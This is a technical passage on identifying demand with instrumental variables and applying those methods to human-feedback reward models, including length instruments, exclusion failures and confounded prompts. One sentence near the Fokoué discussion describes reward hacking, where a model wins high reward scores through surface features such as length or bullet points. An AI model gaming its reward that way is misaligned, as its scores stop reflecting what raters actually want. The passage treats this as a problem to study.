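The second step assumed that every town has a group in which half the consumers buy. Berry and Haile call this the common choice probability condition in a 2022 draft and illustrate it with the election. If the vote shares are 40% for R and 40% for D, with the rest abstaining, then in every metropolitan area with the same candidates and recorded local conditions, some combination of age, income, education and other traits must produce exactly those shares. In an area that is more conservative than the recorded conditions suggest, it may take more education or a lower income to produce them.

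This condition needs only one set of shares, and it does not require any group to be close to unanimous. The economist can check it because the data contain the shares for every combination of attributes.

The 2024 version does without it. After the first step, the economist knows how far apart the indices are for any two shares that occur at the same price. Suppose no group in one town buys more than 45% of the time. The economist can take the missing distance from other towns with the same price, where shares run from 45% to 50%, and add it to the equation.

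### Why only prices need instruments

With market-level data, the inverse function had J shares and J prices as endogenous arguments. With individual data, the equation in the second step fixes the shares at a chosen value, so only the J prices remain on the right-hand side. Identifying demand for ten soft drinks still requires ten cost shifters, but it no longer requires ten exogenous characteristics.

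The characteristics of rival products, the usual instruments for the shares, are therefore unnecessary. They are also unavailable without further restrictions, because the model lets every characteristic affect demand directly. Micro data do make a market's average demographics more plausible as an instrument. Firms adjust their markups to the local population, so these averages affect price. Because the model already accounts for each consumer's own attributes, the neighbours' attributes may affect the consumer's choice only through price. This fails if people copy their neighbours or choose where to live for reasons related to ξ.

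Data from a single market cannot identify the effect of price, however detailed they are. Suppose the economist observes the log-odds of buying, L(c), at every c in one town. If each unit of price lowers the log-odds by 1, then g(c) + ξ must equal L(c) + p, and if each unit lowers them by 5, it must equal L(c) + 5p. Both versions fit the data perfectly because p is the same for everyone in the town. Different products in the town have different prices, but each also has its own ξ, so comparing them does not help without further assumptions.

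McFadden's study of how commuters choose transport used a single market. The estimated effect of price in a single-market study depends on the assumed functional form. Berry and Haile warn in the 2022 draft that readers can easily mistake such an assumption for a mere convenience.

Berry and Haile also warn against control-function methods, a common alternative to the approach above. The economist predicts each price from the instruments and adds the prediction errors to the demand model, as a stand-in for whatever makes price endogenous. This works if, among markets with the same prediction errors, the remaining differences in price come only from the instruments. But the J prices generally respond to J demand shocks and J cost shocks. The J prediction errors cannot summarise all these shocks unless firms' pricing combines the shocks in the same way at every value of the instruments. According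 to Berry and Haile, this method needs strong functional-form restrictions, which even the standard parametric models of demand violate.

### When firms choose the characteristics

Many questions about demand concern only prices. To calculate markups or predict the effect of a merger, for example, an economist needs to know how sales respond to prices but not how they respond to engine size. For these questions, Berry and Haile need the price instruments to be valid among products with the same characteristics, but they do not need the characteristics to be unrelated to ξ.

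An instrument that is random overall can fail this requirement. Suppose a car maker fits a large engine if steel is cheap or if it expects keen buyers. Among cars with large engines, those designed when steel was expensive will tend to have keen buyers, so the price of steel is related to ξ within that group. Using only the change in the steel price since the design was settled can avoid the problem.

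Borusyak and colleagues show that price effects can be identified despite endogenous characteristics even when the economist has only market shares. This is surprising, because J price instruments alone are not enough with such data. In the earlier example, a lottery set a regulated product's price to 1 or 2. The economist could not reject a false inverse that gave an index of pδ instead of δ, because both indices averaged zero at either price.

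Suppose that half the markets sell a basic version of the product and half sell a deluxe one, and that δ averages −1 in the basic markets and +1 in the deluxe ones. This may be because the deluxe version is better, or because the manufacturer sends it to places where people were already keen on the product. Under the false inverse, the average index in deluxe markets is 1 when the price is 1 and 2 when the price is 2. But a lottery set the price, so the average of the true index cannot depend on the price. The economist can therefore reject the false inverse without knowing why the deluxe version sells better.

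### Recentred instruments

The general version of this test uses recentred instruments. Let w be the characteristic and z the exogenous price shock. Take any function R(w, z) and subtract its expected value given w:

R(w, z) − E[R(w, z) | w]

In the example, the price is its own instrument. If w is −1 for basic and +1 for deluxe, the expected value of w × p given w is 1.5w, so the recentred instrument is w × (p − 1.5). Its covariance is 0 with the true index and 0.25 with the false one. Without the subtraction, the covariance of w × p with the true index would be 1.5, because w is related to δ, and the economist would wrongly reject the true index.

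Recentring a function of w alone gives zero, so characteristics can serve as instruments only in combination with the price shocks. Borusyak and colleagues suggest using shocks that arrive after firms have designed their products but before they set prices, such as unexpected movements in exchange rates.

Some wrong inverses always pass this test. If the true index δ is unrelated to the lottery, so is δ³. This doesn't affect predictions about prices. To predict the shares at a new price, the economist calculates the index at the current price and finds the shares that would give the same index at the new one. Two situations with the same δ also have the same δ³, so using δ³ as the index gives the same prediction.

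### Faithfulness

It remains to rule out inverses that pass the test and are not one-to-one transformations of the true index. Shares depend only on δ and p, so any candidate index can be written as a function H(δ, p). Borusyak and colleagues assume a condition that they call faithfulness:

if E[H(δ, P) | W, Z] does not vary with Z, then H(δ, p) does not vary with p.

If a candidate passes the test, its average does not vary with Z. Faithfulness then implies that the candidate does not depend on price, so it is a function of δ alone, and price counterfactuals are identified.

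Faithfulness can fail when the effects of price cancel out. A higher price raises pδ in markets where δ is positive and lowers it where δ is negative. If w were unrelated to δ, these changes would average to zero at every value of w. The characteristic w therefore has to predict δ well.

Instruments and characteristics thus must meet different conditions. The price shock z must be as good as random given the characteristics and must move prices strongly. The characteristic w is a proxy for the unobserved index δ, so it must predict δ and be related to demand only through δ, but it need not be exogenous or cause anything. If a manufacturer sends its best models to regions with keen buyers, w may even be a better proxy. The index can be any function of w and unobserved quality, not just their sum.

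Proxies may still be hard to find, since J products need J strong ones and the characteristics of national products hardly vary between cities.

Faithfulness and completeness are equivalent when prices themselves are random given the characteristics. Otherwise, neither implies the other without further assumptions. Borusyak and colleagues derive faithfulness from completeness under several different restrictions on pricing or on how δ varies with w. An economist willing to assume completeness therefore loses little generality by also assuming faithfulness.

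The effects of changing endogenous characteristics remain unidentified. In the example, the average index is two units higher in deluxe markets, but the economist cannot tell how much of this difference is due to the product and how much to where the manufacturer sells it. The economist could therefore use the data to predict what would happen if the deluxe version cost more, but not if every market got it.

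### What it takes to predict a single market

*Reinterpreting demand estimation* (Chen, 2025) restates these models without mentioning utility or ξ. It starts from potential outcomes, which are the shares a market would have at each possible combination of prices and characteristics. The economist observes one of these outcomes per market and wants to know the others. Researchers who study schooling or job training use the same framework, but they usually estimate only the average effect across many people, while demand economists usually want the answer for a particular market.

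Chen proves that the index and inversion assumptions in Berry and Haile (2014) are equivalent to two statements about potential outcomes. The first, latent homogeneity, is that in every market the same function converts the shares at one set of prices and characteristics into the shares at any other. The second is that, after some transformation of the shares, a change in w has the same additive effect everywhere.

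To see what latent homogeneity excludes, suppose that the price is 1 in two towns and half the people in each buy. In the first town everyone is mildly interested, and sales would fall to 27% at a price of 2. In the second, half the people would buy at either price and the other half would never buy, so sales would stay at 50%. If the towns look the same in every other recorded respect, an economist who assumes latent homogeneity must make the same prediction for both, and it will be wrong for at least one. Random-coefficients models have the same problem. They let tastes differ within each town, but they assume that the spread of tastes is the same in every town unless recorded variables explain the difference.

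Any method that identifies every market's potential outcomes requires latent homogeneity. If the data identify these outcomes, there must be a formula that turns what the economist observes in a market into what would happen there at other prices, and latent homogeneity is the assumption that such a formula exists.

Chen sees a dilemma for industrial economists. They reject average effects because markets differ in unrecorded ways, but they can predict outcomes in individual markets only by assuming that many such differences do not exist.

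Structural economists reply that they cannot answer their questions with averages. Chen quotes Berry and Haile's *Foundations of Demand Estimation*, which describes average responses as "of very limited value in the case of demand". A firm sets its price according to the elasticity in its own market. If the elasticity is −2 in one market and −4 in another, single-product firms will have margins of 50% and 25%. The average elasticity of −3 implies a margin of 33%, which is wrong for both. Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston similarly argue that the average effect of past mergers is a poor guide to the effect of the next one.

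This is a good reason to want predictions for individual markets, but it is not evidence that latent homogeneity holds. Chen does not consider the assumption frivolous, since these predictions require it, but suggests several alternatives for economists who cannot accept it. If consumers in the same market face different prices, that variation can identify the effect of price on the market, which is an average over its consumers. Economists can also settle for averages over similar markets, or for a range of possible answers.

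Another option is to assume that latent homogeneity holds only approximately, but this makes flexible models riskier. Chen draws on Ben Deaner's result that when a model is slightly wrong and its functions can take almost any shape, even unlimited data may be consistent with very different answers. Restricting the functions to a parametric family or to smooth curves narrows the range of answers. A parametric form can therefore be worth keeping even in very large samples, provided it is close to the truth.

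Chen shows that the model can correctly predict price counterfactuals if latent homogeneity holds for changes in price, even if it fails for changes in characteristics. Chen also gives an example in which recentred instruments cannot distinguish between two models. The models differ only in their predictions for changes in w, so the example is consistent with the later result that price counterfactuals are identified.

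### Homogeneity in individual data

Identification with micro data requires a similar assumption. In Chen's restatement, after a transformation common to all markets, the gap between consumers with c = 10 and those with c = 20 must be exactly the same in every market. Researchers who compare trends over time often make a weaker assumption, that the trends would have been parallel on average.

The comparison of the two towns used no instruments and assumed nothing about how prices were set, so it relied on the assumption that g is the same in both towns. If an attribute goes with different tastes in different places, the first step gives the wrong g, and valid price instruments in the second step will not correct the error.

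This assumption is at least partly testable. The first step needs only towns that share one price, so the economist can repeat it with towns that share another price and check whether g is the same. Berry and Haile point out that their model implies falsifiable restrictions of this kind.

### An estimator for individual data

Berry and Haile prove identification but do not provide an estimator. Grigorian (2026), in *Uniformly Consistent Semi-nonparametric Demand Estimation with Micro-Data*, develops one for a more restrictive model. With product characteristics held fixed, it is

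ln(sⱼ/s₀) = gⱼ(c) + ψⱼ(p) + ξⱼ

where s₀ is the share of consumers with attributes c who buy nothing. The logit formula is back, but g and ψ can be any sufficiently smooth functions. Within a market, ψⱼ(p) + ξⱼ is the same for everyone, so it acts as an intercept.

For any candidate g, the estimator sets each market's intercepts so that the predicted shares match the observed ones. If the candidate is good, the prediction errors for individual consumers are unrelated to their attributes. The estimator then splits the intercepts into ψ and ξ by finding a ψ for which ξ averages zero at every value of the price instruments. In practice, it approximates g and ψ with combinations of simple functions, using more of them as the sample grows.

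Each new market adds intercepts to estimate. With only a few consumers per market, these estimates would stay noisy however many markets there were, and the noise could bias the other estimates. Grigorian therefore lets both the number of markets and the smallest number of consumers per market grow without limit. Under further technical conditions, the largest error anywhere in the estimates of g and ψ and the largest error in any market's ξ then both go to zero, which is a stronger guarantee than accuracy on average.

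In simulations with two products, going from 50 markets of 100 consumers to 200 markets of 500 reduced the typical error from 0.71 to 0.29 for the intercepts and from 0.53 to 0.26 for ξ. This was a favourable test, because the true functions belonged to the family the estimator was fitting.

A second set of simulations, with three products, compared the new estimator with a plain logit model and two random-coefficients models. The new estimator predicted changes in shares, substitution between products and consumer welfare more accurately than all three. Grigorian gave the simulated consumers simple differences in taste, which the random-coefficients models could represent well, but made the true effect of price nonlinear, while the three older models were restricted to a linear effect. The result shows how much the wrong price curve can reduce accuracy, and Grigorian does not present it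 as evidence that the older models perform badly in general.

The theory does not yet include confidence intervals or a rate at which the errors shrink. The logit formula also brings back the unrealistic substitution between the BMW, the Yugo and the Mercedes, at least among consumers with the same attributes when unrecorded quality changes. Changes in price can have richer effects, because every price can enter every ψⱼ. But with ten products, each ψⱼ is then an unknown function of ten prices, and estimating such functions takes an enormous amount of data.

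## The case for instruments in human feedback

Economists have to wait for a storm or an exchange-rate movement to shift prices, and then argue that demand didn't shift at the same time. Developers of language models produce the answers that raters compare, so they can create their own supply shocks. They can give the model a random target length, which can't depend on who will rate the answer or how good it would otherwise have been. They can also easily check whether the target changes the length. That leaves only the exclusion restriction to argue about, which is the main reason to think that instruments might work better in feedback than in markets.

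Rawat describes the work connecting econometrics with human feedback as an emerging literature of working papers. Nobody appears to have published a full extension of Berry and Haile's theorems to human feedback, and the derivations below are new applications of their arguments.

### From markets to response pairs

| Market | Human feedback |
|---|---|
| One market | One response pair, A and B |
| Consumers | The pair's raters |
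| Market share, s | Fraction of raters choosing A |
| Price, p | A's length (or confidence, or formality) minus B's |
| Unobserved quality, ξ | A's lead in quality that raters see and the developer has not measured |
| Cost shifter, z | A random setting used to generate the answers |
| Exogenous characteristic, w | A random feature with a steady effect on choice |

Everyone who rates a pair reads the same two answers, so ξ is the same for all of them, as it is for shoppers in one market. A pair has no outside option, and the shares of A and B add up to one. That leaves one share and one index, so J is 1. Inversion then requires only that A's share of the votes always rises when A gets better. This fails for unanimous pairs, where A could improve without its share changing.

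Errors that nobody notices don't affect the shares, so they aren't part of ξ and can't bias an estimate of how length affects choice. But we also can't learn anything about them from that estimate.

### When the link is known

The function that turns an index into a share is called the link, and in the Bradley–Terry model it is the logistic curve. Suppose the developer knows the link F, and length affects choice only through the index:

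s = F(f(p) + ξ)

where f is unknown. Since F always rises, we can invert it and get

F⁻¹(s) = f(p) + ξ

With the logistic link, the left-hand side is the pair's log-odds. If ξ averages zero at every value of z, then

E[F⁻¹(s) − f(p) | z] = 0

This problem has the same form as the fish market example, with log-odds in place of the quantity sold and length in place of the price, so completeness identifies f in the same way. Subtracting f(p) from the log-odds then gives each pair's ξ. The share that A would have received at another length p′ is F(f(p′) + ξ).

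The argument needs these assumptions:

- Each pair has enough raters to reveal its share, and no pair is unanimous.
- The raters of different pairs come from the same population, and the same F and f describe their choices in every pair.
- Unobserved quality adds to the index and does not change the effect of length.
- ξ averages zero at every value of z. Random assignment takes care of everything that precedes the answer, and exclusion has to take care of the rest.
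- Completeness holds, so no non-zero function of p averages zero at every value of z.

A curved f complicates this. A reward model scores each answer separately, so length must contribute h(length of A) − h(length of B) for some function h. If h is a straight line, this depends only on the difference in length, but if not, the developer needs to keep both lengths in the equation and can vary the instruction for A while leaving B's alone. Any two versions of h that fit the data then differ by a function with the same average under every instruction. By completeness, that function is constant, so it cancels out of every comparison.

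An instrument with only two values cannot identify a preference for length that rises and then falls. Suppose lengthening an answer from 100 words to 200 raises its log-odds of being preferred by 0.5, lengthening it from 200 to 300 has no effect, and lengthening it from 300 to 400 lowers the log-odds by 0.5. The instrument is an instruction to be brief. Without it, the model writes 200 words for half the prompts and 400 for the other half. With it, the model writes 100 and 300. The instruction lowers the log-odds by 0.5 for the first half and raises them by 0.5 for the second, so the average doesn't change. The estimated effect of length is zero, as it would be if raters didn't care about length, even though they prefer answers of 200 to 300 words.

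As in the fish example, the solution is an instrument with more values, which the developer can create here by assigning target lengths at random. Each target, such as 100, 150 or 200 words, adds an equation as long as it changes the mix of lengths in a new way. With a finite number of targets, the developer still has to make some assumption about how smooth the curve is between them.

### When the link is unknown

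The known link rests on the assumption that raters share the same taste for length. Suppose instead that each extra unit of length adds 1 to the log-odds for half the raters and subtracts 1 for the other half. If A is better by ξ = 1 and the two answers are equally long, 73% of raters choose A. If A is also two units longer, 95% of the first group and 27% of the second choose it, or 61% overall. If A is instead worse by the same amount, making it two units longer raises its share from 27% to 39%. The same extra length therefore lowers A's share when A is better and raises it when A is worse, which no function of the form F(f(p) + ξ) can reproduce.

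Berry and Haile's market-level model allows for this. With one index it is

s = σ(δ, p), with δ = w + ξ

and the condition to satisfy is

E[σ⁻¹(s, p) − w | w, z] = 0

The unknown function now has two endogenous arguments, s and p, so the developer needs z to shift the length and w to shift the share at a given length. Completeness has to hold for functions of both s and p. In exchange, length can affect choice in any way, as long as the share still rises with δ.

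For w, a developer could plant a random number of spelling mistakes in each answer and count how many more B has than A. One unit of quality, ξ, would then be worth one fewer spelling mistake. This exchange rate has to be the same at every answer length. If mistakes are harder to spot in a long answer, a missing explanation must also matter less, in the same proportion, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Spelling mistakes also come in whole numbers, while shares vary continuously, so completeness would again need smoothness assumptions.

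Recentred instruments might avoid the need for an exogenous w. Borusyak and colleagues require only a good proxy for δ that is fixed before the random shock. An existing reward model's scores for draft answers might be a good enough proxy if the drafts were written before the model writing them received its length target.

If raters agree about length and the developer doubts only the logistic curve, an easier method is available. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) studies reward learning when the link function is completely unknown. Any increasing transformation of the reward difference could then fit a single set of comparisons. A rich set of comparisons among three or more answers rules out every such transformation except multiplication by a constant, because A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, and no other increasing transformation always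 preserves this sum.

Kallus's model has no unobserved quality, because the reward can depend on everything in the text and the random part of each choice is unrelated to the answers. But with many raters per pair, the argument also works when ξ is present, because differences in unobserved quality also add up along the chain. The vote shares then identify the link up to its unit, and one instrument can identify the effect of length as before. In practice, telling links apart takes a great many votes because their predictions differ so little. If A beats B and B beats C with 80% of the vote each, A should beat C with 94.1% under the logistic link and 95.4% under the probit link.

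### Using the raters' attributes

Rater attributes can replace w in the more general model, following Berry and Haile's result for individual data. One continuous attribute is enough because J is 1. However, the labels A and B are arbitrary, unlike the names of products or political parties. If older raters preferred A in every pair, swapping the labels would make them prefer B, so age can have no general effect on choosing A. The developer first has to assign the labels using something recorded, for example by always calling the formal answer A and the chatty one B. Age can then shift choices towards A.

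The three steps now go through. Let c be the rater's age and g(c) + ξ the index. Among pairs with the same difference in length, the developer sees how far apart two ages must be to move the share from, say, 50% to 60%, and uses many pairs to trace out g. In each pair, the developer then finds the age c* at which raters split evenly. This gives

g(c*) = f(p) − ξ

with f(p) now standing for the index at which half the raters choose A. A random length target identifies f if completeness holds for p. If older raters are keener on formal answers, and it takes older raters to keep a longer formal answer level, then the extra length is costing it votes. Finally, pairs with the same ξ and different lengths show how the response varies with age.

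The method works without planted mistakes or a known link, but it needs dozens of raters of different ages for each pair, so it can't be used with only one label per pair. It also requires ξ to add the same amount for every rater, which makes expertise a poor choice for c. A subtle error lowers experts' opinion of an answer but not novices', so ξ would vary with c. Attributes that affect raters' taste are safer choices than those that affect what raters can see.

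Economists with individual data can use a town's average demographics as an instrument for price. Human feedback has no counterpart to this instrument, because a language model usually writes without knowing who will rate the answer.

### Candidate instruments

The most natural instrument is a randomised instruction to be brief, hidden from the raters so that they don't judge whether the model obeyed it. Relevance is easy to test. The instruction should come from the developer, because users who ask for brevity may be those who prefer short answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar study this kind of confounding, in which a user's objective influences both the prompt and the choice. In their experiments, they control how often the prompt type matches the user's objective, and the confounding disappears when the prompt type is random. Assigning the instruction at random after the prompt arrives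 has a similar effect.

The exclusion condition is harder to meet. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports what happened when models writing essays were strongly urged to make an effort.

| Feature of the essay | Change | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +17.0 | 0.46 |
| Rare words per thousand | +10.4 | 0.47 |
| Depth of argument | +0.35 | 0.39 |
| Coherence | +0.24 | 0.29 |

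A panel of language-model judges tended to prefer essays with more of each. The exact figures may not carry over to an instruction to be brief, or to human raters, whose tastes may differ. But anyone who used the instruction to try harder as an instrument for length would have credited length with the effect of better arguments. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason to expect this problem in general. Language models learn which features go together in real writing, so an instruction about one feature can change others that are correlated with it.

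A token cap stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments it writes in. The cap shortens only answers that would have exceeded it, so any estimate applies only to those answers. The shortened answers also break off mid-sentence, which raters will dislike whatever they think of length. Telling the model about the cap in advance avoids the broken endings, but it makes the cap another instruction to be brief.

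Sampling temperature controls how readily the model picks less likely words. It might hardly affect length, which would make it an irrelevant instrument, and high settings make the writing less coherent. A random seed is pure chance, but it determines the whole text, so a seed that produces a long answer may also produce a thorough one. Imai and Nakamura warn that such noise can confound experiments on text in unknown ways. Their method requires the model to give the same output whenever it receives the same prompt.

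A platform that draws its models at random provides a strong instrument for length, since some models write much more than others. But the models also differ in accuracy, tone and layout. With many models, exclusion can hold despite differences in quality, as long as the wordier models are no better or worse on average. There is little reason to expect this, because developers work on length and quality together.

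A model update is similar. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) uses a decision-maker's changing scoring rule as an instrument for the features that people adjust in response. Updating a language model also changes the features of its responses, but it changes unmeasured features as well as measured ones. The users and their prompts may also differ between votes cast before and after the update. Serving both versions at random would fix this second problem, and the instrument would then be a random draw between two models.

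The characteristics of rival products are standard instruments in markets because competition makes a product's markup depend on them. The features of a rival answer lack this justification. The model writing A normally doesn't see B, so nothing about B can influence A's length. B's length does change p, but only because p is the difference between the two lengths, and B's length is confounded with whatever else is good or bad about B. A random feature of B, such as planted spelling mistakes, can form part of w but cannot replace z.

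### Why length is not like price

When steel becomes more expensive, the price of a car already in production rises, but the car stays the same. A shock to the length of an answer also changes its content. A model told to be brief might leave out an example or a caveat, and raters respond to the omission as well as to the word count. This is the most important difference between markets and feedback, and randomisation does not remove it.

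Imai and Nakamura's separability condition requires that one can change the feature of interest without changing the other features that matter. In one of their examples, the feature is whether a sentence uses a male pronoun, and the confounder is whether it mentions a lawyer or doctor. "He is a doctor" can become "She is a doctor" with the profession unchanged, so separability holds. In another, the feature is the title "Mr." and the confounder is the male pronoun. Changing "Mrs." to "Mr." in "Mrs. Park loves her children" also requires changing "her" to "his", so separability fails. Length is closer to the second case, because lengthening an answer without adding content means adding filler, and the experiment then measures the effect of filler.

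When a language model simulates a shopper, price may be confounded with other features of the market even if the experimenter changes only the price. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) asked a model to act as a shopper, told it what a product cost and compared the resulting demand curve with a human one, averaging over 40 products. The curves differed. The proposed explanation is that the stated price also led the model to assume other things about the market, such as what competing products cost.

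The bias from such side effects is simple to calculate. In the earlier invented example, raters subtracted 0.2 from the log-odds for each unit of length, and length equalled the random nudge z plus quality. Now let each unit of z also add κ units of quality. The instrument's estimate becomes

−0.2 + κ

and the regression slope becomes −0.2 + (1 + κ)/2.

| Quality added per unit of z (κ) | Instrument | Regression |
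|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.35 |
| 0.3 | +0.10 | +0.45 |
| 1 | +0.80 | +0.80 |

An instrument with a modest flaw can still be better than the regression. In this example, the instrument's estimate is less biased for any κ between 0 and 1, but it has the wrong sign once κ exceeds 0.2.

Weak instruments increase the bias. If a unit of z adds only π units of length, the bias is κ/π. When π is 0.25, a κ of 0.05 cancels the whole effect of length, and a larger κ reverses it. The essay experiment suggests that real values of κ could be much larger. The exhortation added 0.46 standard deviations of length and 0.39 of argument depth. If a standard deviation of depth raised the log-odds that raters prefer an essay by 0.5, the estimated effect of a standard deviation of length would be too high by 0.42 from this source alone.

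It may be easier to defend a claim about the direction of the bias than a claim that there is none. If a brevity instruction can only remove useful content, κ is positive and the instrument overstates how much raters like length. A finding that raters dislike length would then be convincing despite the bias, but a finding that they like it would prove little. This reasoning fails if the instruction also makes the model write more clearly.

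Developers can also measure the side effects and give each one its own instrument. Suppose a unit of length lowers the log-odds by 0.2, a unit of depth raises them by 0.6, and a brevity instruction removes one unit of length and half a unit of depth. The log-odds change by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Dividing by the change in length gives an estimate of +0.1 per unit of length, which has the wrong sign. A second instruction, to replace a general remark with an example of the same length, adds half a unit of depth and raises the log-odds by 0.3, so a unit of depth is worth 0.6. The brevity instruction's loss of depth therefore accounts for −0.3, and removing one unit of length accounts for the remaining +0.2. Exclusion now has to hold only for unmeasured features. This seems the best prospect for instruments in feedback, although each extra feature requires another instruction that changes the features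 in different proportions.

The developer also has to know which features to measure. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) trains a model to find what an intervention changed in a body of text. When the intervention altered both formality and punctuation, texts with both changes scored highest, at 0.940, and texts with only one scored lower. A tool like this could reveal side effects nobody thought to look for, but it wouldn't show which of them raters care about.

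Another check is to try several brevity instructions. If length has a constant effect and is the only thing the instructions change that raters care about, every instruction should give the same ratio. If the ratios differ, at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Matching ratios are weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because every instruction might also cause the model to drop its examples.

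Some developers may not need the effect of length alone. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) distinguishes an isolated effect, in which the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without the attribute, from a natural effect, which includes the language that usually comes with the attribute. Someone deciding whether to tell a model to be brief needs the total effect of that instruction, which they can measure by comparing win rates with and without it. They don't need to divide by the change in length. Training a reward model to stop rewarding padding requires something closer to the isolated effect.

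### What researchers have proposed so far

Work on instruments is further along in reinforcement learning with recorded rewards, where logged actions may depend on something missing from the log. Liao, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use instruments to learn how actions change the state of the world. *Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs* (2022) gives a two-stage estimator of how well a given policy would perform, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) assumes a new instrument at every decision. Li, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity*, correct for an additional bias that arises when a learner's own estimates influence the data it collects next. In all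 this work the reward is recorded in the data, whereas in human feedback it has to be inferred.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how this can fail when a driver responds to the braking of the car in front but the learner has no record of that braking. The example does not provide an instrument to address the problem.

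Imai and Nakamura use an instrument for judgements of text, though for a different purpose. Survey respondents read biographies of political candidates, and some may not register that a candidate served in the military. The instrument for whether a respondent perceives military service is whether the biography mentions it. The method estimates how perceiving military service affects the rating among people who perceive it only when the biography mentions it. It assumes that the mention never makes anyone less likely to perceive military service, and that it affects the rating only through perception. Imai and Nakamura concede that the second assumption may fail, because a reader can be influenced by something without noticing it.

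The same design could apply to feedback, with hedging words as the instrument for how confident an answer seems. It would not solve the problem of correlated content. Imai and Nakamura handle that separately by adjusting for a compact summary of the text's other features, which they estimate from the language model's internal representation. They prove that the effects of perceived features can be identified, but their main application, to military background, estimates the effect of the actual feature.

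Fokoué comes closest to proposing an instrument for reward learning itself, as a remedy for reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores through surface features such as length or bullet points. The proposal is to assign response templates at random, constraining the format independently of the content, and to estimate

Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D)

where Z is the template, Y is the true preference and D is the response. Fokoué says that the ratio gives the effect of response quality on preference, and that Z must therefore affect Y through quality and not through surface features. But a template that changes the format and leaves the content alone does the reverse. If D measures quality, the denominator is zero. The template would make more sense as an instrument for format, with D measuring the number of bullet points, for instance. The developer could then estimate how much of a reward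 model's liking for bullet points reflects their real effect on raters.

Fokoué does not test the instrument on data or in simulation. The paper's one simulation of reward hacking uses double machine learning, which adjusts for measured features.

A first trial would not be expensive. If a brevity instruction raises an answer's win rate from 50% to 55%, about 1,600 votes with the instruction and 1,600 without it, each on a separate pair of answers, would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Most of the effort would go into finding out what else the instruction changed.

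## The case for randomising the responses

Economists need instruments because they cannot set prices at random. Developers of language models choose which answers raters see, so on this view they could run a randomised experiment directly, and an instrument would only roughly imitate it.

In the invented example of answer length, the regression gave +0.3 when the true effect was −0.2. If the developer sets length at random without changing quality, the covariance of length and quality is zero, and the same regression gives −0.2.

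Randomising length takes more than drawing answers at random from a pool. The draw makes the answers a rater sees independent of the rater's tastes, so the developer can find out how often answer A beats answer B. But if the longer answers in the pool are also more careful, length and care are still confounded after the draw. This doesn't matter for ranking the answers in the pool, but a reward model needs to learn which features of A made raters prefer it.

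### Responses as treatments

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the problem in the language of medical trials. The texts a rater reads are the treatment, and the rater's choice is the outcome. For every prompt and pair of answers, each rater has a potential outcome, which is the choice they would make if shown them. The developer observes a tiny fraction of these choices and needs several assumptions to predict the rest.

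Consistency means that the recorded choice is the one the rater would make whenever they received these texts. It fails if something outside the texts affects the choice, such as which answer appears on the left or how quickly each loads. Unconfoundedness means that, given what the developer has recorded, the texts a rater sees are unrelated to the choices that rater would make. Randomly assigning both the prompt and the answers guarantees this.

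Positivity requires every possible text to have some chance of appearing, which is hopeless if taken literally. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ different sequences of 100 words, and almost none of them will ever appear in any data set.

Latent positivity is a more realistic substitute. Suppose raters respond only to a limited number of underlying features of a text, such as its truthfulness and how well it follows instructions. The developer then only needs each combination of these features to have some chance of appearing. If every truthful answer in the data also follows instructions, and every untruthful one fails to, no number of votes will show which quality raters reward.

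Latent positivity is similar to completeness in that both require enough variation in the data. Completeness concerns how richly the instruments move the endogenous variables, while latent positivity concerns the features themselves. If a combination of features is missing, a developer, unlike an economist, can have somebody write answers that contain it.

### When two good qualities go together

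Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how reward models perform when some combinations of qualities are rare. They used UltraFeedback, a data set that scores each answer separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. They varied the correlation between these two qualities by selecting the training pairs, then tested the models on similar pairs and on pairs where the correlation was about −0.8, so that the more truthful answer usually followed the instructions less well.

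With a training correlation of 0.6, the reward model predicted 67.8% of choices correctly on pairs like those it had trained on, and 59.7% on other pairs. Guessing would get 50%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by nearly half on the other pairs.

A correlation of 0.6 is not extreme. In a linear model with the two scores as inputs, it would leave 64% of the variance in each score unexplained by the other, and the developer would need about 56% more pairs to estimate either effect with the same precision than if the scores were uncorrelated. Latent positivity can hold at this correlation, in which case unlimited data would separate the two qualities. But a reward model has to find the qualities in the text instead of receiving the scores, and a blend of the two may predict the training choices well enough without separating them.

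Some of the drop may occur because close choices are harder to predict, and the choice is probably closer when one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. Even so, the result is a good reason to design data in which the features are nearly unrelated, instead of relying on whatever separate variation already exists.

### Users who write their own prompts

Randomising the responses on a chat service does not remove the confounding that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar study, in which a user's objective influences both the prompt they write and the response they choose.

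Suppose that programmers choose the longer of two answers 30% of the time and students choose it 70% of the time, whatever the subject. Programmers write 90% of the coding prompts and 10% of the history prompts, and students write the rest. The developer sets the length of every answer at random. The longer answer wins 34% of the time on coding prompts and 66% of the time on history prompts. A reward model that takes only the texts as input will learn that shorter answers are better for coding questions, although neither group's preference depends on the subject.

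The two percentages are correct for the people who currently write these prompts, but they become wrong when the mix of users changes. If a new course brings in students who write half of the coding prompts, the longer answer will win 50% of the time on those prompts, while the reward model still predicts 34%. Giving the reward model each user's identity as an input would solve this, but only if both groups write both kinds of prompt. If programmers never ask about history, the data contain no evidence of which answers to history questions they prefer.

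Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this using HH-RLHF, an Anthropic data set in which some prompts ask for help and others try to provoke harmful answers. They gave each user an objective, either helpfulness or harmlessness, and gradually increased how often the objective matched the type of prompt. They then tested the reward models on mismatched cases, such as a user who cares about harmlessness judging answers to an ordinary request for help. When the objective and prompt type always matched in training, the three models got 54.9%, 53.8% and 53.5% of the mismatched cases right.

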